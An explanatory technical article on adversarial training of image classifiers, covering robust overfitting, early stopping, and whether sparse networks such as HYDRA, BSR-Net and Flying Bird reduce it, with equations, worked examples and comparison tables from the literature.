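# Sparsity as a remedy for robust overfitting in adversarial training

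## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and sparse networks

Adversarial training makes neural networks more resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. An ordinarily trained image classifier may label a photograph of a cat correctly, then call it a truck after someone shifts the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Such altered images are called adversarial examples. Adversarial training generates new ones against the network throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It takes many times more computation than ordinary training, and the network's resistance to attack on unseen images peaks partway through training and then declines. This decline is called robust overfitting.

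Sparse networks, in which most of the weights are zero, come from separate research aimed at smaller models that need less computation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied them to robust overfitting in *Sparsity Winning Twice*. They claimed that sparsity during adversarial training substantially reduces robust overfitting, keeps accuracy comparable or better, and saves most of the computation. How far that claim holds depends a good deal on what one measures and which dense network (one that uses all its weights) one compares with.

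### The objective and the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

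Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation from the allowed set S. The attacker looks for the δ in S that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low (the outer minimum). If the loss is low for every δ in S, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image.

The result therefore depends on S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker can usually change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so this is a change of at most eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

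Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, which direction raises the loss. Each step moves every value by α in that direction, then clips any perturbation that exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit is 8/255, α is 2/255 and brightening a pixel raises the loss, a perturbation of +7/255 moves to +9/255 and is clipped to +8/255. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of this size on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues used ten in training and twenty in evaluation.

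Training then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that a gradient descent step computed at the worst perturbation also lowers the min-max objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because real networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues found in experiments that the adversarial loss fell steadily anyway. Their wide residual network on CIFAR-10 kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

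Adversarial training takes more computation because of its inner loop. An ordinary training step sends a batch of images forward through the network once and sends gradients back once. With ten PGD steps, the network does both ten more times before its weights are updated, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. Chen and colleagues measure computation in FLOPs (arithmetic operations, not machine time) and count a backward pass as two forward passes. By that convention, each image takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per epoch (one pass through the data) in ordinary training and 33 in adversarial training. This matches their total for the dense network of 297 million forward passes, which is 45,000 training images times 200 epochs times 33.

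### Why PGD alone is not enough

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because a weak one can miss perturbations within the limit that would fool the network, making the network look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to two main causes, its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer does not make it much stronger. With cross-entropy, when a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This can happen merely because the network's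 output scores are large. Scaling up all the scores by the same factor changes none of the network's decisions but may stop the attack from working. On a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, Croce and Hein found that an attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while a more varied set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

That set of attacks is AutoAttack. It has four components:

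- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, whose value does not change when the output scores are rescaled.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

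An image counts as broken if any one of the four attacks succeeds. The settings are the same for every network, so researchers cannot, deliberately or by accident, tune an attack badly against their own defence. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and the gap was more than ten points for 13. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It has since become the common way to compare defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an AutoAttack result for each of its models, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) put their number at more than 120.

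The drop in robust accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is smaller for well-behaved adversarially trained networks, but still as large as many claimed improvements. The dense ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) that Chen and colleagues used as their baseline had a robust accuracy of 51.10% under 20-step PGD and 47.41% under AutoAttack.

### Best and final checkpoints

During training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. The final checkpoint is the copy saved when training ends. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, which are held back from training. Chen and colleagues used a tenth of the training images for validation, then evaluated both checkpoints on the test set.

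Robust overfitting is the fall in robust test accuracy as training goes on, usually measured as the best accuracy minus the final accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In the dense ResNet-18 of Chen and colleagues, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 51.10% to 43.61%, a loss of 7.49 points. The same network lost 5.82 points under AutoAttack, so the measured size of the effect depends on the attack.

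The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, measured at the same point in training. Robust overfitting instead compares robust accuracy on one set of images at two points in training. For the same dense network, the gap was 38.82 points. If that gap was measured at the end of training, the network by then withstood the attack on about 82% of the training images and fewer than half of the test images.

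In an invented example, network A trains for 200 epochs. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaks at 50% at epoch 105. By epoch 200, this test accuracy has fallen to 43%, while accuracy on attacked training images has reached 85%. Networks B and C are variants of A with the same peak.

| Network | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust training accuracy | Final robust test accuracy | Robust overfitting (best minus final) | Robust generalization gap at the end |
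|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 85 | 43 | 7 | 42 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 43 | 7 | 27 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 48 | 2 | 42 |

Network B overfits exactly as much as A, and its gap is much smaller only because it has learned its training images less thoroughly. Network C barely overfits, but its gap is as wide as A's. In all three cases, keeping the best checkpoint gives a 50% network. A smaller gap or a smaller fall is an improvement in the course of training, but the most robust network from the run may be no better. It can even be less robust. A network that climbs to 45% and stays there shows no robust overfitting, but it is worse than A, B and C at their best.

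### Sparsity, masks and changing connections

Sparsity is the fraction of a network's weights that are zero, so a network at 90% sparsity uses one weight in ten. A binary mask m, with one entry per weight, marks which weights are used. Applying the mask turns a dense network f(x; θ) into the sparse network f(x; m ⊙ θ), where θ is the vector of weights and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication.

A network can reach a given overall sparsity by giving every layer the same sparsity or by making large layers sparser than small ones, and the choice affects both accuracy and the amount of computation. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, trained ResNet-50, a larger residual network, at 80% sparsity both ways. With the same sparsity in every layer, it needed 23% of the dense network's operations. With sparser large layers, it needed 42% and was somewhat more accurate.

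The older way to get a sparse network is to train a dense one and then prune it, which requires the compute to train the dense network first. Sparse training keeps most weights at zero from the start. Static sparse training chooses the mask of nonzero weights once, for example at random or from a short preliminary run, and keeps it fixed. Dynamic sparse training regularly removes some connections and adds others, usually in equal number, so the mask changes at constant sparsity.

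Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, change the mask during training because a random pattern of connections may not suit the data. After each epoch, their method removes the fraction of weights closest to zero and adds the same number of new connections at random. RigL (Evci and colleagues) also removes the smallest weights, but adds the connections with the largest gradients because these should reduce the loss fastest.

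The example below shows one RigL-style step on a toy layer with ten possible connections. Four are in use, so the sparsity is 60%. A dash marks a connection that is switched off.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.80 | – | – | −0.05 | – | 0.30 | – | – | −0.60 | – |
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | −0.04 | −0.40 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
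| Weight after | 0.80 | – | – | – | – | 0.30 | 0.00 | – | −0.60 | – |

Connection 4 is removed because it has the smallest weight in absolute value. Connection 7 is added because it has the largest gradient in absolute value among the unused connections. The mask changes from 1001010010 to 1000011010, so four weights are still in use. The new weight starts at zero, so adding it does not change the network's output. At the next ordinary training step, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an unchanged gradient, it becomes 0.04. The rule of Mocanu and colleagues would have chosen the new connection at random.

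The step needs gradients for all ten connections, including the six unused ones, so doing it constantly would cancel much of the saving. Evci and colleagues did it once every 100 training steps. They replaced up to 30% of the active connections at first and fewer as training went on, then stopped replacing them about three-quarters of the way through.

In ordinary training, the moving mask helps. On ImageNet, Evci and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy for ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity with a static random mask, 74.6% with RigL, and 76.8% for the dense network. When they trained RigL five times as long, it came within 0.2 points of the dense network but used slightly more computation.

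### What to compare a sparse network with

The case for sparsity is less obvious in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying clean images does, and that small networks under PGD training sometimes learned only to give every image the same label. On that evidence, removing 90% of the weights looks unwise. However, Mocanu and colleagues had noticed that their sparse restricted Boltzmann machines, which model data without labels, trained stably where fully connected ones overfitted. Static masks gave this stability as well as changing ones, and the researchers attributed it to the small number of weights. Neither result shows how sparsity affects an adversarially trained image classifier. Chen and colleagues tested this with a static method, Robust Bird, and a dynamic one, Flying Bird.

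Their dense ResNet-18 reaches 51.10% at its best and 43.61% at the end of training. A sparse network that finished at 47% would be more than three points better than the dense network's final checkpoint and about four points worse than its best one. Comparison with the final checkpoint shows whether sparsity limits the damage done by training too long, while comparison with the best checkpoint shows whether sparsity gives a more robust classifier than a dense network with early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation data. A sparse method that beat only the final checkpoint might still be worth having if it saved enough computation.

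## Early evidence on whether sparsity helps or hurts robustness, 2018 to 2021

Researchers had studied sparsity and robustness for about four years before Chen and colleagues tied sparsity to robust overfitting, with conflicting results. Some found that sparse networks were harder to fool than dense ones, while others found that robustness fell faster than ordinary accuracy as weights were removed. Most of the disagreement is explained by whether the networks were adversarially trained and how many weights remained after pruning.

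### Pruning ordinarily trained networks

The early case for sparsity came from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. They used ordinary training, without adversarial examples, on two small networks for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and two deeper networks for CIFAR-10. They then pruned each network in rounds, setting the weights closest to zero to zero and retraining the rest, and attacked it at each stage.

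They used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGS) changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in a single step, and a randomized version, rFGS, takes about as little computation. For these two, they measured accuracy on the attacked images. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean distance, that changes the label. For these, they measured the average distance needed, so a higher number means a more robust network.

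On all four architectures, both robustness scores rose as weights were removed, until the network became too sparse to perform well. Robustness could start to fall before ordinary accuracy did, so a pruned network could still classify clean images well and already be easier to attack. Guo and colleagues also tested two publicly available, heavily compressed MNIST networks. The one with 98.21% sparsity kept 38.2% accuracy under FGS, against 26.6% for its dense original, but DeepFool needed a smaller change to fool it (1.11 against 1.39). The one with 99.07% sparsity did worse than its dense original on both measures, with 67.9% accuracy under FGS against 78.9%, and a DeepFool change of 1.74 against 2.72.

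They also offered a theoretical argument, which starts from a known guarantee. No perturbation smaller than γ can change the label of an image x, where

$$\gamma = \min_{k \neq \hat{y}} \frac{g_{\hat{y}}(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k}$$

Here g_k(x) is the network's score for class k, and ŷ is the class it predicts. L_k is a local Lipschitz constant, the most that the difference between the scores for ŷ and k can change per unit of perturbation near x. The guarantee holds only within the neighbourhood where L_k applies. Guo and colleagues proved that if weights drop out at random, an upper bound on the average L_k falls as sparsity rises. A smaller L_k makes γ larger, which makes the network more robust.

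The proof covers only the denominator of γ. Removing weights can also shrink the numerator, which is the predicted class's lead over its rivals. For example, halving every weight in the last layer halves both and leaves γ unchanged. Lowering the upper bound on L_k also doesn't guarantee a lower L_k, and the experiments removed the smallest weights, not random ones. The theorem gives reason to expect some benefit from sparsity, but the main evidence comes from the experiments.

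For linear classifiers, the link between sparsity and robustness is more direct but more limited. An attacker who may shift every pixel by ε can move the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so having few weights gives the attacker less influence over the score. This advantage disappears against attacks limited by Euclidean distance. When Guo and colleagues pruned a linear classifier that separates ones from sevens, the distance DeepFool needed to change its prediction fell slightly after the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001.

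Guo and colleagues noted that two workshop submissions from the same year, by Luyu Wang and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, reached opposite conclusions about pruning and robustness.

A later measurement shows how little robustness an ordinarily trained network can have. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional layers with 15.3 million weights, in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. It classified 95.0% of clean images correctly and 0% of images under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255. Guo and colleagues did not run PGD. Their sparse networks needed a somewhat larger perturbation to be fooled, or withstood a single-step attack more often, but this is far short of classifying half of all images correctly under PGD. Because an ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy under PGD, testing one could not show how much robust accuracy pruning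 removes from a network that has some.

### Pruning adversarially trained networks

Sehwag and colleagues studied sparsity because small devices need small networks, while adversarial training favours large ones. In one experiment, they trained VGG4, a small network with 0.46 million weights, from scratch at different sparsities. At 75% sparsity and ε = 8/255, robust accuracy fell to 74% of the dense network's. Under ordinary training at the same sparsity, clean accuracy fell only to 92% of the dense network's. Even with a much weaker attacker, at ε = 2/255, robust accuracy fell to 79%. Larger networks lost robust accuracy more slowly as sparsity rose, but still faster than they lost clean accuracy.

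The usual pruning method was to train a dense network adversarially, remove the smallest weights, and fine-tune the rest on adversarial examples. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the smallest weights were the wrong ones to remove. Their method, HYDRA, gives every weight in the trained dense network an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself. For 20 epochs, it keeps the weights frozen and trains only the scores. At each step, the network uses only its top-scoring connections, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce the adversarial loss. HYDRA then removes the lowest-scoring connections and fine-tunes the rest for 100 epochs.

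HYDRA pruning reduced robust accuracy, but by less than removing the smallest weights did. The dense VGG-16 had 51.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD. HYDRA kept 49.5% at 90% sparsity and 41.7% at 99%, while removing the smallest weights gave 47.7% and 34.1% at the same sparsities. AutoAttack lowered the scores of dense and pruned networks by similar amounts (to 48.3% for the dense VGG-16 and 44.8% for a pruned one at 95% sparsity), so the pruned networks' robustness was not merely an artifact of PGD. These networks also trained on 500,000 extra images with machine-assigned labels, which raises robust accuracy, so their scores are not comparable with the 51.10% of Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18.

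There were exceptions. Under the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the dense VGG-16 reached 44.2% robust accuracy and HYDRA's version at 90% sparsity reached 45.1%, though clean accuracy fell from 79.4% to 76.6%. One possible explanation is that the dense checkpoint had already overfitted, which would make any network pruned and retrained from it look better by comparison, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether it had.

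Another apparent exception comes from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where a pruned Wide ResNet (a residual network with extra channels) reached 62.8% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, against 60.1% for its dense original. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) later tested a HYDRA network with the same architecture, dataset, sparsity and clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 88.8% under a single-step attack, 43.9% under 50-step PGD and only 30.6% under AutoAttack. This drop suggests that the network's gradients mislead weaker attacks, a failure Croce and Hein had described, so the gain over the dense network is doubtful.

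Another result from Sehwag and colleagues helps separate the effect of having fewer weights from the effect of choosing which to keep. They took the ordinarily trained VGG-16 with 0% robust accuracy and removed half its weights, leaving the rest unchanged. When they chose the mask by minimizing the adversarial loss, robust accuracy rose to 43.5%. So sparsity can make an ordinarily trained network much more robust, but only when adversarial examples guide the choice of mask. In effect, they adversarially trained the mask instead of the weights. The pruning rule of Guo and colleagues, which prunes by magnitude, uses no adversarial examples.

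### When pruning costs little

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) reported in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* that sparsity improved the robustness of adversarially trained networks. They trained dense networks on ten-step PGD examples at ε = 8/255, pruned 30%, 60% or 90% of the weights, retrained adversarially and tested with 100-step PGD. Of the four pruning methods they compared, two removed single weights, chosen either layer by layer or across the whole network, and two removed whole filters or channels.

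Their results are weaker than their conclusion suggests. On CIFAR-10, four of the 31 pruned networks they reported had higher robust accuracy than their dense originals. All four were ResNet-18s at 30% or 60% sparsity, and the largest gain was 0.52 points over the dense score of 49.40%. At 90% sparsity, the best ResNet-18 scored 47.09%. No pruned VGG-16 or DenseNet improved, and one DenseNet fell from 44.26% to 36.68%. The evidence is stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where nine of eleven pruned ResNet-18s improved. The best, at 90% sparsity, scored 17.26%, against 14.43% for the dense network.

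Wang and colleagues also used the word sparsity more broadly than most, counting weights that were merely close to zero. They extended the bound of Guo and colleagues to show that L_k cannot exceed a product of norms of the weight matrices. Their claim about the number of non-zero weights comes from setting p = 0 in that bound, but the theorem covers only p = 2 and p = ∞, so this step is unproven. The objection about the numerator also applies here.

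Wang and colleagues got their largest gains on CIFAR-10 from dense networks. In a procedure they called inverse weights inheritance, they found a sparse subnetwork, trained it adversarially, copied its weights back into the full network, reset every other weight to its original random value, and trained the whole network. A VGG-16 built this way reached as much as 47.59%, against 44.68% for one trained normally. They read this as evidence that sparse weights and high capacity work together. A better starting point explains the gain at least as well, since every weight in the final network was free to change.

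These results conflict less with the VGG4 experiment when the networks are compared by the number of weights they have left. VGG4 at 75% sparsity has about 115,000 weights, while VGG-16 at 90% sparsity has about 1.5 million, more than three times as many as the dense VGG4. Sehwag and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger networks. At 90% sparsity, WRN-28-10, a very wide residual network, lost only 0.3 points of robust accuracy, while the narrower WRN-28-4 lost 2.0 according to their main table (their text gives 1.4). Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training needs capacity, and a large network can lose most of its weights and still have enough. The effect of 90% sparsity therefore depends heavily on the network's original size.

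Wang and colleagues found that for three of their four pruning methods, sparse networks that kept the weights of their dense parent almost always did better than networks with the same structure retrained from random weights. This suggests that getting a good sparse robust network required adversarially training a dense one first.

### Sparse from the start: BSR-Net

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021) tried to avoid that drawback in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*. Their method, BSR-Net, keeps the network sparse throughout adversarial training while rewiring its connections.

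BSR-Net treats the choice of connections as a sampling problem. It combines the adversarial loss with a prior that favours sparse networks, and it adds noise to the gradient steps so that training explores good configurations instead of settling immediately on one. Each connection has a fixed sign s and a trainable magnitude θ. While θ is positive, the weight is s·θ. When θ drops below zero, the connection switches off and a randomly chosen one switches on, which keeps the number of active connections constant.

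For example, a connection with s = −1 and θ = 0.03 has a weight of −0.03. If the next update lowers θ by 0.05, θ becomes −0.02. In ordinary training the weight would cross zero and become +0.02, but in BSR-Net the connection is removed and an unused one elsewhere takes its place. *Balance is Essence* (2023), a later paper on sparse training, summarizes the rule as pruning all negative weights and growing new ones at random, where "negative" refers to θ and not to the signed weight. The method of Mocanu and colleagues also grows connections at random, but it requires fixing in advance what fraction of the weights to drop.

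To test whether moving the connections during training mattered, Özdenizci and Legenstein compared BSR-Net with two kinds of static network. One had a random mask. The other had the same number of connections in each layer as the final BSR-Net, so it shared any advantage that came from how the connections were distributed across layers. They concluded that robust training from a sparse start worked because the connections were rearranged. Chen and colleagues also compared static and moving masks a year later.

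The table compares BSR-Net with the alternatives for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, in percent. The BSR-Net row comes from Li and colleagues, and the other rows come from Sehwag and colleagues. Both groups used the extra images, and their scores for HYDRA's networks agree to within half a percentage point.

| Network | Needs a dense network first | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
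|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse from scratch, static mask | No | 74.7 / 45.6 | 34.4 / 24.6 |
| Smallest weights removed, then fine-tuned | Yes | 78.8 / 47.7 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA | Yes | 80.5 / 49.5 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| BSR-Net | No | 80.9 / 49.6 | 74.0 / 42.3 |

The dense VGG-16 reached 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy. BSR-Net's robust accuracy was about two points lower at 90% sparsity and almost ten points lower at 99%. Under AutoAttack, the gaps were 3.3 and 10.9 points. For WRN-28-4, the dense network had 57.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 54.0% for BSR-Net at 90% sparsity and 45.1% at 99%. BSR-Net beat a static mask by four points at 90% sparsity and nearly 18 at 99%, although that comparison is across two papers whose training recipes differ in the details.

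Özdenizci and Legenstein reported that BSR-Net outperformed pruning methods that begin with a dense network. Li and colleagues, who were proposing a competitor to both BSR-Net and HYDRA, found that BSR-Net performed about as well as HYDRA on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 and about two points worse with WRN-28-4. Even matching HYDRA would be an achievement, since BSR-Net never trains a dense network. Later benchmarks tested pruned robust networks more widely.

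These results do not directly measure robust overfitting, because the published comparisons give one robust accuracy per network, not how far it fell from the best checkpoint to the final one. Wang and colleagues reported each network at the point where the sum of its clean and robust accuracy was highest, which hides most of any late decline. The closest anyone had come to testing sparsity as a remedy for robust overfitting was in 2020, when Rice and colleagues included the L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, among the regularizers they tested.

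## How robust overfitting was found and early stopping answered it, 2020

In ordinary training, more epochs rarely do harm. A network with enough weights can memorize its whole training set and still classify new images well, and by 2020 most researchers trained until the training loss stopped falling. Researchers already knew that adversarially trained networks generalize less well. According to *Exploring memorization in adversarial training* (2022), Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a network can withstand attack on almost 100% of its training images but far fewer test images. Rice and colleagues found a different problem, which they named robust overfitting, in which robustness falls late in training.

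They measured robust error, the share of attacked images that a network gets wrong. A robust error of 43.2% equals a robust accuracy of 56.8%.

### What happens when the learning rate drops

The main experiment repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues on a Wide ResNet with ten times the channels of the basic design (width factor 10). Training lasted 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Right after the first drop, robust test error under ten-step PGD fell sharply to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling.

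The training logs in *robust overfitting* (2020), the code repository of Rice, Wong and Kolter, record such a drop epoch by epoch. In the run below, a ResNet-18 trained for 110 epochs, and its learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 60. All figures except the loss are accuracies in percent.

| Epoch | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust test loss | Standard test accuracy |
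|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 (last before the drop) | 46.0 | 47.2 | 1.41 | 73.4 |
| 60 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 1.27 | 79.8 |
| 64 (best) | 56.3 | 52.6 | 1.25 | 81.1 |
| 80 | 60.1 | 50.5 | 1.34 | 82.6 |
| 109 (final) | 63.9 | 48.1 | 1.50 | 83.3 |

Before the learning rate drop, the network was about as robust on test images as on training images. One epoch at the lower rate raised robust test accuracy by 4.5 points. Over the 45 epochs after that peak, accuracy rose 7.6 points on attacked training images and fell 4.5 points on attacked test images, leaving the network barely more robust on test images than before the drop. Accuracy on clean test images kept rising, so monitoring only clean accuracy would not have revealed the overfitting.

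The repository's notes recommend stopping one epoch after the learning rate drop, which often gives the best result. In this run, doing so would have lost less than a point. In another run, the learning rate started at 0.3 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100, and the best checkpoint came at epoch 116.

Robust overfitting started when the learning rate dropped abruptly, so Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules on CIFAR-10: a reduction in many small steps over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine curve, and a cyclic schedule in which the rate climbs and then returns to zero. All four produced robust overfitting, and the best checkpoint of each was less robust than the best checkpoint under the abrupt schedule. The cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final networks worse. On SVHN, where training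 began at a learning rate of 0.01, robust error started to rise before any drop. This suggests that robust overfitting is triggered by training at a low learning rate rather than by the sudden change.

### The same pattern on four data sets

Rice and colleagues then measured the effect on four data sets, both under the usual per-pixel limit and under a limit on only the total Euclidean length of the changes to the image. The table gives robust test error in percent.

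| Data set | Attacker's limit | Best checkpoint | End of training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 per pixel | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | Euclidean | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
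| ImageNet | Euclidean | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The best figure is the lowest test error of any epoch, while the final figure is an average over the last five epochs, so even a flat but noisy curve would show some rise. The noise, measured as the standard deviation over the last five epochs, was at most about half a point on the CIFAR data sets but 8.9 points on ImageNet with the per-pixel limit.

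The ImageNet rows are a less reliable guide than the CIFAR results to the size of the effect for other reasons too. Rice and colleagues continued training published robust models at a low learning rate instead of training from scratch. The per-pixel model's robust error first improved from 66.4% to 62.7%, then got worse. Its error on clean images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, whereas on CIFAR-10 clean error fell slightly over the same stage of training. So the ImageNet models lost accuracy in general, not just robustness. The Euclidean limit for ImageNet is also uncertain, since it is 76/255 in the results table, 128/255 in the main text, and 3 in the appendix and the released script.

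Robust overfitting also appeared with other forms of adversarial training, including a faster version that uses a single attack step. That version can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the single-step attack. Testing the training images with a stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because during robust overfitting the network's robustness on those images keeps improving.

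### Early stopping against TRADES

In 2019, the leading alternative to plain PGD training was TRADES, a method by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues. Its loss balances accuracy on clean images against a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, much lower than the results then known for plain PGD training.

Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with plain PGD, kept the best checkpoint, and measured a robust error of 42.3% with the attack from the TRADES evaluation. Their own PGD attack was slightly stronger and gave robust errors of 43.2% for plain PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES. When they trained TRADES to the end of a 200-epoch schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Most of TRADES's reported advantage had come from comparing an early-stopped network with networks trained to the end.

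Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the original TRADES code did stop early, ending training at epoch 76, one epoch after it lowered the learning rate. They also found that TRADES and Rice and colleagues had used different settings, including weight decay, a small pull of every weight towards zero at each step. It was 2×10⁻⁴ for TRADES and 5×10⁻⁴ for Rice and colleagues. Pang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with plain PGD at both values and kept the best checkpoint each time. The larger value raised robust accuracy from 52.08% to 56.60% under PGD, and from 48.72% to 52.19% under AutoAttack. When they retrained TRADES with better settings, it achieved the best AutoAttack results of its time.

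Early stopping did not account for the whole result. Rice and colleagues had claimed that it could match virtually all recent algorithmic gains, but this was too strong for TRADES, which had been run with a poor weight decay. A plain PGD network is still a strong baseline when it is trained with sensible settings and stopped at the right time. According to the notes in *robust overfitting*, the released CIFAR-10 model ranked fifth overall on AutoAttack in April 2020, and first among defences that used no extra data.

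### Choosing the checkpoint honestly

All the comparisons above used the test set to pick the best checkpoint, which gives the result an unfair advantage. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random and trained a ResNet-18 on the other 49,000. The checkpoint that was most robust on those 1,000 images had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint from the same run that did best on the test set.

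A thousand images are enough to choose a checkpoint, even though an accuracy near 50% measured on that many has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, which is more than the difference between most neighbouring checkpoints. Every checkpoint is tested on the same images, so much of that error cancels out. The curve is also fairly flat around its peak. In the ResNet-18 run tabulated above, each of the first twelve epochs after the drop was within about a point of the best, so choosing the wrong one would have lowered accuracy only slightly. Stopping for good soon after a drop at epoch 100 also saves nearly half of a 200-epoch run.

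Early stopping can lower clean accuracy, which tends to keep rising while robustness falls. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and selected a checkpoint using a tenth of the training images as a validation set. The early-stopped network had 51.06% robust accuracy and 81.62% clean accuracy, compared with 49.25% and 83.73% for the final network. On CIFAR-100, stopping early gained 7.1 points of robust accuracy and lost only half a point of clean accuracy.

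Their CIFAR-10 network lost 1.8 points of robust accuracy after its peak, while the same architecture lost 7.49 points in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The amount of robust overfitting thus depends heavily on the details of training, and a remedy can improve more on a baseline that overfits badly.

### Remedies that did not beat early stopping

Rice and colleagues tested the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, trying a range of strengths for each and reporting the best. The remedies included L1 and L2 penalties, which add a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights. They also included cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels.

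| Method | Best robust error | Final robust error | Final error on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| L1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.9 |
| L2 penalty | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

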